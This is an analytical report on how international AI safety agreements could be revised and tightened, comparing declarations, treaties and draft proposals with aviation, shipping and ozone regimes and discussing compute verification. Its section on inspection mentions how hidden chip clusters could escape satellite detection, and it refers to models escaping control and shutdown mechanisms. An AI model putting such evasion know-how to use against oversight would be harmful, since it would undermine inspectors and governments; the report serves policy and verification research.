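The parties to the Montreal Protocol can bring forward a phase-out date by a vote that binds them all. No AI agreement gives its parties a similar power. The declarations that governments signed in 2026 contain no procedure for making them stricter, and the Council of Europe's AI convention lets any single party block an amendment. Researchers have drafted more detailed proposals for who could raise a requirement, by what vote, and what would happen to a state that refused, but no government has adopted them.

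### Declarations without a revision procedure

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, from September 2026, is probably the closest governments have come to asking for an AI counterpart to ICAO. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The list from the President of the Republic of Finland consists of the Commission's president and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain the difference.

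The signatories want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability that triggers extra duties, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The signatories did not specify who would measure this, or whether the governments that met could adopt a stricter rule by majority. If everyone had to agree, the least willing government would determine how strict the rule could be, at a time when states needed to act quickly.

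Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a second text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also signed the Call, but France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

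The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with technical standards and tests that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", but they do not set out how to update the tests. Developers must comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Each government therefore decides how strict its standards are, and a developer in a country with weak ones could keep its promise by meeting them. Developers also agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion. Their firmest promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

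The lack of a procedure has the advantage of speed. Like the Vienna Declaration on nuclear safety, the Paris text applied as soon as governments adopted it, and the same signatories could agree on a stricter text at their next meeting or abandon the current one just as quickly.

A wider group meets at the United Nations, where 170 countries took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay and his co-lead and co-author, Costa Rica's technology minister, want the UN to create a "common reference baseline for safety" from existing texts, such as the G7 code of conduct and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Many states could accept such a baseline because it would require little beyond what governments and companies have already endorsed. For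 the same reason, it would have little of what Downs and colleagues call depth.

The United States has used a domestic agreement instead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that commits them to voluntary safety measures and has no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). In October, around 400 researchers from 34 countries argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, a leading researcher who did not sign their call, has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures.

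### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has opened for signature a treaty that obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 28, a party can propose an amendment, which takes effect only if the organisation's Committee of Ministers approves it and every party then accepts it.

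Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a party that refuses an amendment keeps the old rule in force for every party. This is stricter than the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets willing parties adopt an amendment among themselves. If a non-European state such as Japan ratified the AI convention, it could block an amendment by withholding its acceptance, but it would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, where only Council of Europe members sit.

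States can get around the clause in two ways. First, the preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so a group of states could write a stricter protocol and leave the convention as it is. Second, each party declares how it will deal with private companies. It can apply the convention's principles to them directly, as Norway does, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine does. A party can change its declaration at any time without anyone's consent, so it can raise its level of protection alone. It can also lower it, as long as it respects its existing human rights obligations.

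The convention would be poorly suited to setting a frontier AI minimum. It does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. Much of what a minimum would cover happens at that stage, such as testing a model before release and protecting its weights from theft.

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, 20 months after it opened for signature. The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

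### Why the United States and China stay out

Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call. Three of them then signed the Paris Declaration, so they evidently did not object to joint statements on AI safety in general. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in the week of the Call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency, and he may have preferred not to commit himself beforehand. The UK had also declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but for different reasons. The government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

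The American objection goes further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He wanted sovereign nations to govern the technology instead. Vice President JD Vance had given an economic reason at the Paris summit, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also criticised foreign governments for tightening their rules on American companies.

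The American position also follows from the country's place in the industry. If each state had one vote, governments with no frontier developers could outvote the United States, which hosts most of them, and the rules would fall mainly on American companies. ICAO reduces that problem by reserving Council seats for the states of chief importance in air transport. The weakness in the American argument is that the United States cannot protect itself from foreign models by regulating its own, so it needs some influence over what other governments require.

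Washington has allowed some cooperation. In October 2026 the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, Reuters reported. But the episode shows how much a host government can control, because Britain has some of the most experienced public evaluators in the world, and they could not test American models early until Washington allowed it.

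China, by contrast, supports global AI governance in principle. It signed the 2025 Paris statement that the United States and Britain refused, and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The most detailed Chinese-led argument is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its writing group came almost entirely from Chinese institutions, although a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the project. The paper calls for a framework centred on the UN. It criticises some countries for pursuing strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades, which it says makes other countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety.

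The report does not state official policy, but the complaint suggests why China might distrust an agreement designed by others. The Call also looks to the UN, so a general objection to a UN body cannot explain China's absence. China may have preferred its own initiative, or seen little reason to endorse a text that did not address access to advanced chips. It may also not want foreign evaluators in its laboratories, a concern the United States would share.

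### Certifying states and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. It would check whether a government's rules for AI developers, and its enforcement of them, met international standards. The design is based on ICAO, the IMO and the FATF. The proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

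If a state failed certification, certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain its AI, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to it. A commitment to impose these bans could be a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading could lose its own certificate. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA and the EU each decide for themselves whether to restrict a country's airlines.

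Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major players that agree on minimum standards, then using trade rules to draw in others. Downs and colleagues argued for the same small-to-large sequence. The founders would settle the standards and the certification process through the new organisation. The paper's summary does not specify what majority they would need to raise a standard later.

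The voting rule matters because raising the standard would have automatic consequences. Suppose ten certified states vote on a higher standard that two cannot meet. If the others adopt it, they must embargo those two. A government that favours the higher standard but trades heavily with one of the weaker states has a reason to vote against it. The penalty that keeps states in could make members slower to raise the standard, unless a grace period gives the weaker states time to catch up.

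Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban, because they could not tell from a car whether an uncertified country's model helped write its braking software. Aircraft are easier to check because they carry a certificate that names their home state. The ban on chip exports would be easier to apply, since few companies make advanced chips, but it would work only if the countries that control the supply joined. China would probably see it as an extension of the export controls it already resents.

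### Slow articles and fast technical limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely. Its central limit is on the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

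A limit on training operations weakens if nobody changes it. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have reduced the operations needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 27 × 10²⁴ today. To hold ability constant, members would have to lower a 10²⁴ limit to about 3.7 × 10²² over those three years. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, though Scher and colleagues accept that some progress would continue. It also has a technical body test approved models to see whether the limits need revision.

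The draft sets different procedures for changing its articles and its technical limits. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can amend the articles by consensus. The technical body can change definitions and methods, but either council member can veto the change. In an emergency, the body's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

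Ordinary and emergency changes differ in what happens when the council does nothing. An ordinary technical change stands if neither government vetoes it, much as an ICAO amendment stands unless enough states object. An emergency change lapses after a month if neither government approves it. Scher and colleagues favour the council's veto partly because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the veto can also block tighter limits, so it does not ensure that they tighten over time.

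Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. The council could ignore their recommendations, and an amendment would bind every party once the United States and China agreed. Scher and colleagues reason that any agreement needs both states, and that fewer decision-makers can react faster. They allow for a larger council, though each new member would also have a veto.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a review conference open to all parties would assess every three years how the agreement was working. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, which the parties review every five years but have never amended. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and think it may need to be shorter still.

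A government that disliked a new limit could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. The regimes for aviation, shipping, health and ozone are all far less coercive. In the example of ten states, this much compulsion would let the two keenest members set a floor of 9 and keep most of the others. But a state that foresees these terms has a strong reason never to join, unless it fears superintelligence as much as the authors do.

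### Ceilings that are meant to rise

Unlike a safety minimum, a limit on training is a ceiling on what developers may do. Many supporters of a ceiling expect governments to raise it once the risks are under control, so they need a rule for loosening it as well as tightening it. Finke (2026) set out to provide such a rule in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke found that none of the older arms, climate and ozone treaties surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

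Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on a limit on AI training, and compares possible conditions for relaxing it using four tests. In order of importance, a condition should track whether the risk has really fallen, leave governments enough control over their own policy, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is clear and familiar, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, and someone could deliberately cause an accident to keep the limit in place. A council of experts might assess the risk well, but governments may not want to be bound by its judgement.

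The recommendation combines several of these. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The limit would therefore lapse unless governments acted to keep it. By contrast, the last CFC cut in the 1987 Montreal Protocol would take effect unless governments voted to stop it. Finke accepts the risk of a lapse because governments that can see a way out are more likely to join.

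The same concern explains the shorter notice for withdrawal, four months instead of the twelve in the superintelligence draft. Finke reasons that a state outside the agreement might suddenly build enough computing power to catch up, and that members should be able to respond in about four months, the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. But four months' notice gives the remaining members little time to react to a departure. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

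On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree among themselves on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Such an arrangement would loosen the limit on ability only as it tightened the requirements for protection.

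The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which usually goes with greater ability.

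A single number of this kind would give regulators a unit comparable to the tonne in the ozone treaty. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that the measure would work. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves at tasks through rewards for success. A developer that had reached the limit could, for example, keep improving its model's hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

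The disagreement is about measurement, not whether to have limits. It would still have to be settled before anyone could enforce the limits, because a company that doubts the measurements can always claim that a rival has passed the limit unnoticed.

### Commitments that became weaker

AI rules have also loosened. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause if a model's dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. The organisers of a November statement whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" count the decision against it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

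Anthropic's reasoning matches that of state 5 in the earlier example, which stays under a strict rule only as long as its competitor does. A company can also change its own policy without a vote, a notice period or the loss of a certificate, so none of these keeps a unilateral pledge in place when competition increases. This supports the case for common rules, but it also suggests that AI companies would lobby against a common rule that left out any serious competitor.

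The European Union has delayed part of its binding 2024 AI Act. Duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start date to December 2027 for most of these uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

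The delay did not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October 2026 that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The delay recalls the American complaint about ICAO dates that industry could not meet. The EU had written the dates into the law, so it needed new legislation to change them. That made moving them slow and public, but legislators can loosen the Act with the same majorities they need to tighten it.

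### How far AI moves while governments decide

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length, mostly for software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a procedure that takes *t* months. ICAO needs about two years to take a standard from first proposal to adoption, which is enough time for 6.7 doublings, or about a 100-fold increase.

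The table applies the same formula to other procedures. They cover different stages of rule-making, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Procedure | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the superintelligence draft | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| ICAO, adoption to effective date | 4 | 1.1 | 2 times |
| Montreal Protocol, 1990 adjustment | 8 | 2.2 | 5 times |
| Health Regulations, notification to entry into force in 2025 | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
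| SOLAS, shortest wait after adoption | 18 | 5 | 32 times |
| ICAO, first proposal to adoption | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Superintelligence draft, interval between reviews | 36 | 10 | 1,000 times |

The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A hundredfold increase would bring them to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Governments that began drafting a rule for the 27-hour models would adopt it when developers were releasing the 2,700-hour models.

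The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR put task length at about an hour in March 2025, and it rose to 27 hours over the following 20 months, which is one doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, task length would grow about fiftyfold in two years. METR also changed to harder tasks during those 20 months, which makes the one-hour and 27-hour figures hard to compare. The formula is meaningless over long periods. The 2005 amendment on nuclear material took ten years and ten months to enter into force, and over that time the formula would give 36 doublings and a task length of more than 200 million years.

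Task length is not a measure of danger either. A model that can work on software for a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more likely to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards may improve in the same period. The calculation does show how quickly the facts behind a number go out of date, and the effect depends on what the number describes. A rule covering every model that could complete a 27-hour task would still cover the strongest models two years later, but it would also cover many ordinary ones, and the safeguards it required would date from a weaker generation. A limit on training operations would instead cover too few models, because new ones could stay below it and still be more capable than those it was written to stop.

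## Design options for an AI minimum that tightens

Governments would need to agree on how to revise an AI minimum when they agree on how strict to make it, because a two-year revision procedure suits aircraft better than frontier models. Other treaties and existing AI drafts suggest eight features that governments could combine. The table shows which features already appear in an AI text and which are only inferred from other fields. No worldwide AI agreement has tested any of them.

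| Feature | Closest precedent | AI text with a similar idea |
|---|---|---|
| Short treaty with changeable technical annexes | ICAO, SOLAS | Draft treaty on superintelligence |
| Small core without opt-outs | ICAO's rules over the high seas | None: inference |
| Differences that lapse unless renewed | SOLAS one-year exemption | None: inference |
| Duties that start at a capability threshold | None close | September 2026 Call, company safety policies |
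| Emergency changes with later confirmation | ICAO's power to skip consultation | Draft treaty on superintelligence |
| Higher vote for loosening than for tightening | Last CFC cut in the 1987 Montreal Protocol | None: inference |
| Audits of national regulators | ICAO's USOAP | Trager and colleagues |
| Market access and assistance | Airline bans, Multilateral Fund | Trager and colleagues |

### A short treaty, changeable annexes and a fixed core

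The treaty could be a few pages long. Each member would promise to keep a regulator for frontier developers, admit auditors, share reports of serious incidents and follow a set of technical annexes. The annexes would hold everything likely to go out of date, such as test procedures, security requirements for model weights and numerical thresholds. Parliaments would vote once on the treaty, but not on later changes to the annexes. A council of members would amend an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change would apply to every member that did not object within a set period.

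Scher and colleagues leave many details of their draft treaty on superintelligence to annexes, citing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. That treaty's text leaves out the details of inspections, which each country agreed separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Trager and colleagues similarly propose that governments agree on the structure of a new organisation within six months of a summit, without waiting for the standards.

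If this design fails, the likely cause is a dispute over what an annex may contain. For decades, governments accepted changes to ship construction rules without ratifying each one, but they objected when IMO tried to add a charge on emissions through the same procedure. An AI treaty could lower this risk by listing the subjects annexes may cover and requiring ratification for anything that raises money or bans a whole line of research.

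Some rules lose much of their value if even one member departs from them. For frontier AI, the candidates are rules that members must protect the most dangerous models' weights, warn other governments immediately when a thief takes the weights or a model escapes control, and have a working way to shut a model down. Members would have no right to opt out of these rules. ICAO's rules over the high seas are only a loose precedent for this. Scher and colleagues mention another, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

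Negotiators would be tempted to add to the core, and each addition could drive members out, because a state could then avoid the rule only by leaving. In the ten-state example, a core at level 1 keeps everybody, while a core at level 3 loses two states unless aid or market access changes their minds. States might also accept the core and never check one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

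### Departures that lapse

Outside the core, a member could depart from a rule if it published the exception, explained it and gave an end date. The exception would last one year, and the member could renew it up to twice, each time with audited evidence of progress. When the exception ended, the full rule would apply.

This option combines ICAO's notices with the time limit in SOLAS. It would help distinguish states that cannot comply from states that would rather not, since a government making no effort would have nothing to show the auditor. A promise like Portugal's, to change a rule by 2009, could not stay on the list for years after that date. Other governments would also know where to send help.

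The weakness is that when a difference lapses, a government that still cannot comply is in breach of the treaty. It may then leave, or decide that it is safer not to report its next difference. Pausing the deadline while promised aid is late would remove one unfair case. Publishing every difference could also do harm, because a list of countries with weak protection for model weights would help thieves. Members could share such entries only with one another.

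### Thresholds, emergencies and unequal votes

A duty that applies once a model reaches a capability threshold can tighten in practice without a vote. Members might agree, for example, that any model able to break into a well-defended network unaided must undergo outside evaluation before release. As models improved, the duty would cover more of them. The World Internet Conference lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose own safety policies link a model's capabilities to its risks.

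Scher and colleagues limit training operations rather than capabilities because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A workable rule could use the number of operations to decide which models a developer must test, and the test results to decide which further duties apply.

Governments would still argue about the numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that set a strict limit on training. All four aim to prevent catastrophe, but their limits differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

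For sudden dangers, a wider agreement could copy the thirty-day emergency changes in the superintelligence draft, but let the whole council confirm them by its usual two-thirds vote. It could also allow emergency changes to tighten rules but not relax them. The director-general, who orders these changes, might still hesitate to act against a government on the council, because in the draft those governments appoint the director-general and can recall them. Thirty days may also be too short for governments to examine technical evidence, so a measure could lapse while the danger continued.

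Requiring a larger majority to loosen the minimum than to tighten it would give the agreement a real ratchet, which ICAO lacks. On a council of 40, tightening might need two-thirds, or 27 votes, and loosening four-fifths, or 32. Fourteen members could then block a stricter rule, and nine could block a weaker one. In the ten-state example, suppose the floor is 5 and competition from outside the agreement lowers every state's tolerance by three levels. Seven states would then want a lower floor and would get it under a two-thirds rule, but under a four-fifths rule the other three could keep it at 5. The seven could still report differences or leave, so the higher vote would do more to keep the floor in the text than to keep states complying with it.

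Members would also need to define loosening. If the council replaced one hacking test with another, some models might face more duties and others fewer. A simple definition would count a change as loosening if it removed a duty from any model. That would make it harder to drop obsolete rules, such as the old chapter on radar data links that ICAO removed.

Another reason for care, according to Finke, is that a government with too little control over its own policy is more likely to break the agreement.

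### Audits, market access and help

An international AI organisation could audit regulators as ICAO does, with a lighter workload. If six states hosted all the frontier developers, ICAO's present pace of about 12 full audits a year would allow two audits of each state annually.

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, national regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign officials would see fewer trade secrets. The organisation could monitor companies directly if a government lacked the capacity and asked for help. Trager and colleagues warn that some states might try to use the organisation to obtain the laboratories' technology. An audit of a regulator can miss a dangerous model, so a stricter option is to station inspectors inside the companies. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

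Losing access to chips could put more pressure on a state than losing landing rights does. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A state that lost access to this supply chain would struggle to replace it.

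The plan by Trager and colleagues links certification to trade restrictions. States normally have to act together to punish a violator, but under this plan they would have to act together to avoid punishing one. The plan's weakness is that a few countries control the supply and might use that control for other purposes or exempt themselves.

Assistance would pay for regulators and evaluators in countries that have neither. The World Internet Conference notes that the UN secretary-general has reported on ways to finance such help through voluntary contributions. Voluntary contributions are a weak way to fund a standard that keeps rising, because each increase adds costs while donors can still give less. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a better model, since its members agree on a budget every three years.

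### Four packages compared

Governments rarely choose these features one at a time. The aviation, shipping and ozone regimes and ordinary ratification each combine several. The last row of the table is an inference about which failure seems most likely if an AI agreement copied one of these combinations in full.

| | Aviation | Shipping | Ozone | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to raise a rule | Two-thirds of a 40-member council | Two-thirds of parties present | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of developed and developing countries | Varies, followed by ratification, often by two-thirds |
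| A state that does nothing | Owes the new rule | Owes the new rule | Owes the new rule | Keeps the old rule |
| How a reluctant state stays | Reports a difference, with no end date | Objects alone, or takes a one-year exemption | Extra time for developing countries, otherwise no way out | Does not ratify |
| Pressure and help | Audits, airline bans, assistance | Port inspections, audits | Trade limits, shared fund | Little |
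| Time taken in one case | 28 months from first review to adoption | At least 18 months after adoption | 8 months after adoption | Nearly 11 years after adoption |
| Likely failure for AI | Departures never end | Large states prevent adoption | Covers only things that officials can list and count | Rule arrives after the models it was for |

The ozone procedure would suit an AI rule that sets a number, such as the training size above which developers must test a model. Governments would ratify the list of things to measure, and later votes would change only the figures. The procedure would suit testing methods poorly, because adding a new test is more like adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty than bringing forward a phase-out date. Testing methods could follow the shipping model, with its one-year exemptions. Changes to the treaty itself would still need ratification. The most useful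 part of the aviation model would be its audits, since its open-ended differences, which let countries depart from a standard indefinitely, are the part least suited to a fast-moving risk.

### Three rounds with ten states

The ten-state example shows how fast such an agreement could tighten. The states start with tolerances from 1 to 10. After each round, market access and aid raise every state's tolerance by one level. As before, a state that cannot meet the floor files a difference and does as much as it can tolerate.

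| Round | Tolerances | Slow schedule: floor | States filing | Total protection | Fast schedule: floor | States filing | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 3 | 2 | 27 | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| 2 | 2 to 11 | 4 | 2 | 37 | 5 | 3 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 to 12 | 5 | 2 | 47 | 7 | 4 | 60 |

On the slow schedule, each of the ten states adds one unit of protection per round, so the total rises by 10. Two states file differences each round, and none leave. On the fast schedule the total is higher, but one more state falls short each round. By the ninth round all ten would be filing differences, and none would be meeting the minimum.

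The gap matters most if differences lapse. On the slow schedule, state 1 always catches up after two rounds. It files a difference from the floor of 3 in round 1 and reaches 3 in round 3, then files a difference from the floor of 4 in round 2 and reaches 4 in round 4. A rule that ended every difference after two rounds would therefore never put it in violation. On the fast schedule, state 1 files a difference from the floor of 5 in round 2 but can tolerate only 4 when that difference ends in round 4, so it would have to break the rule or leave. To keep both the time limit and all the members, the floor can rise only as fast as tolerance does.

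The extra protection on the fast schedule also does not reduce weakest-link risks, because the least protected state supplies 3 units in round 3 on either schedule. The figures depend on aid and market access working in every round. If they stopped working after the first round, a floor of 5 in the third round would leave four states filing and a total of 40 instead of 47.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

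Nearly every ICAO member has its own airlines or airports, so almost all members both make the rules and bear the cost of following them. But a few states host nearly all frontier AI developers. An agreement among those states would cover most of the danger, which makes a strict rule easier to start. The rule would also be easier to undermine, because most other members could vote for stricter standards without having any developers to apply them to.

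Military AI is harder to leave out of a civil minimum than military aircraft are, because military aircraft have a duty of due regard for civil traffic, which deals with much of the danger that a fighter poses to an airliner. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their plan. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the major AI projects of the future as ones in which governments take part. If that happens, a civil minimum would cover a shrinking share of the most capable systems. A separate series of summits on military AI has met since 2023, and its results include a call to action and a blueprint, according to the World Internet Conference.

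Models also cross borders as files. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, but nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. They consider it feasible to prevent large-scale further training of those models, but not to prevent their use. A tighter rule would therefore mainly affect models that developers have not yet released.

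The right to depart from a rule is also more dangerous in AI than in aviation. When a country files a "difference", reporting that it does not meet an ICAO Standard, the people most at risk are those who fly on its airlines or through its airspace. A difference from an AI rule may do no harm while the country has no frontier developers, but great harm once a company moves there to escape stricter rules. One option would be to end a state's differences automatically when a developer above the threshold starts work on its territory. This is an inference with no precedent in aviation, where a state can file a difference however many aircraft it registers.

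The World Internet Conference similarly recommends learning from ICAO and IMO about common standards, liability and tracing accidents, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions because AI's risks spread more widely and have less clear boundaries.

### What inspectors could check

Most research on checking AI agreements concerns limits on training, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm both that declared chips did what their owner reported and that nobody has an undeclared data centre or a scattered collection of chips large enough to break the rules.

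Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying. Three rely on people and could give some assurance with little preparation: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The other three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. A determined state could probably get around all three of these until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

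Scher and Thiergart sort verification tasks by difficulty. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. It is harder to show that known chips are not being used in a banned training run, since the run could be split across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. It is also hard to prove that the model being tested is the one the company uses. Some chips can run code in a sealed area that accepts only programs both sides have approved, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Most of the methods they examine need years of development.

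Hidden chips are the largest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, but it was looking just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

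Data centres' computing power can be measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia AI chip. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 of these if nobody has tried to hide it, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling units that look like those of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Whether this matters depends on the limit that governments choose. The time a hidden site would need to reach the limit is the limit divided by the site's total speed, and each H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second. The table shows this time for the strictest and loosest of the four proposed limits.

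| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless hidden | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and hard to hide | 3 hours | 117 days |

These times assume that the chips run at full speed without interruption. At a more realistic half speed, the times double but the pattern is the same. Satellites could help police a limit of 10²⁷, because a site small enough to escape them would need years to reach it, but they could not police a limit of 10²⁴. If members lowered that limit to 3.7 × 10²² over three years to keep pace with better algorithms, the 100 chips in the container would reach it in about four days. A training limit therefore becomes harder to check each time it is lowered, unless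 officials have already found the existing chips and track every new one. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few factories make them.

Their figure of 10,000 rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also left out legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop inspections before technical limits do.

Research is even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the algorithmic improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known method could find every group of eight chips. But only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. As AI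 systems take over more of the research, interviews with people will reveal less.

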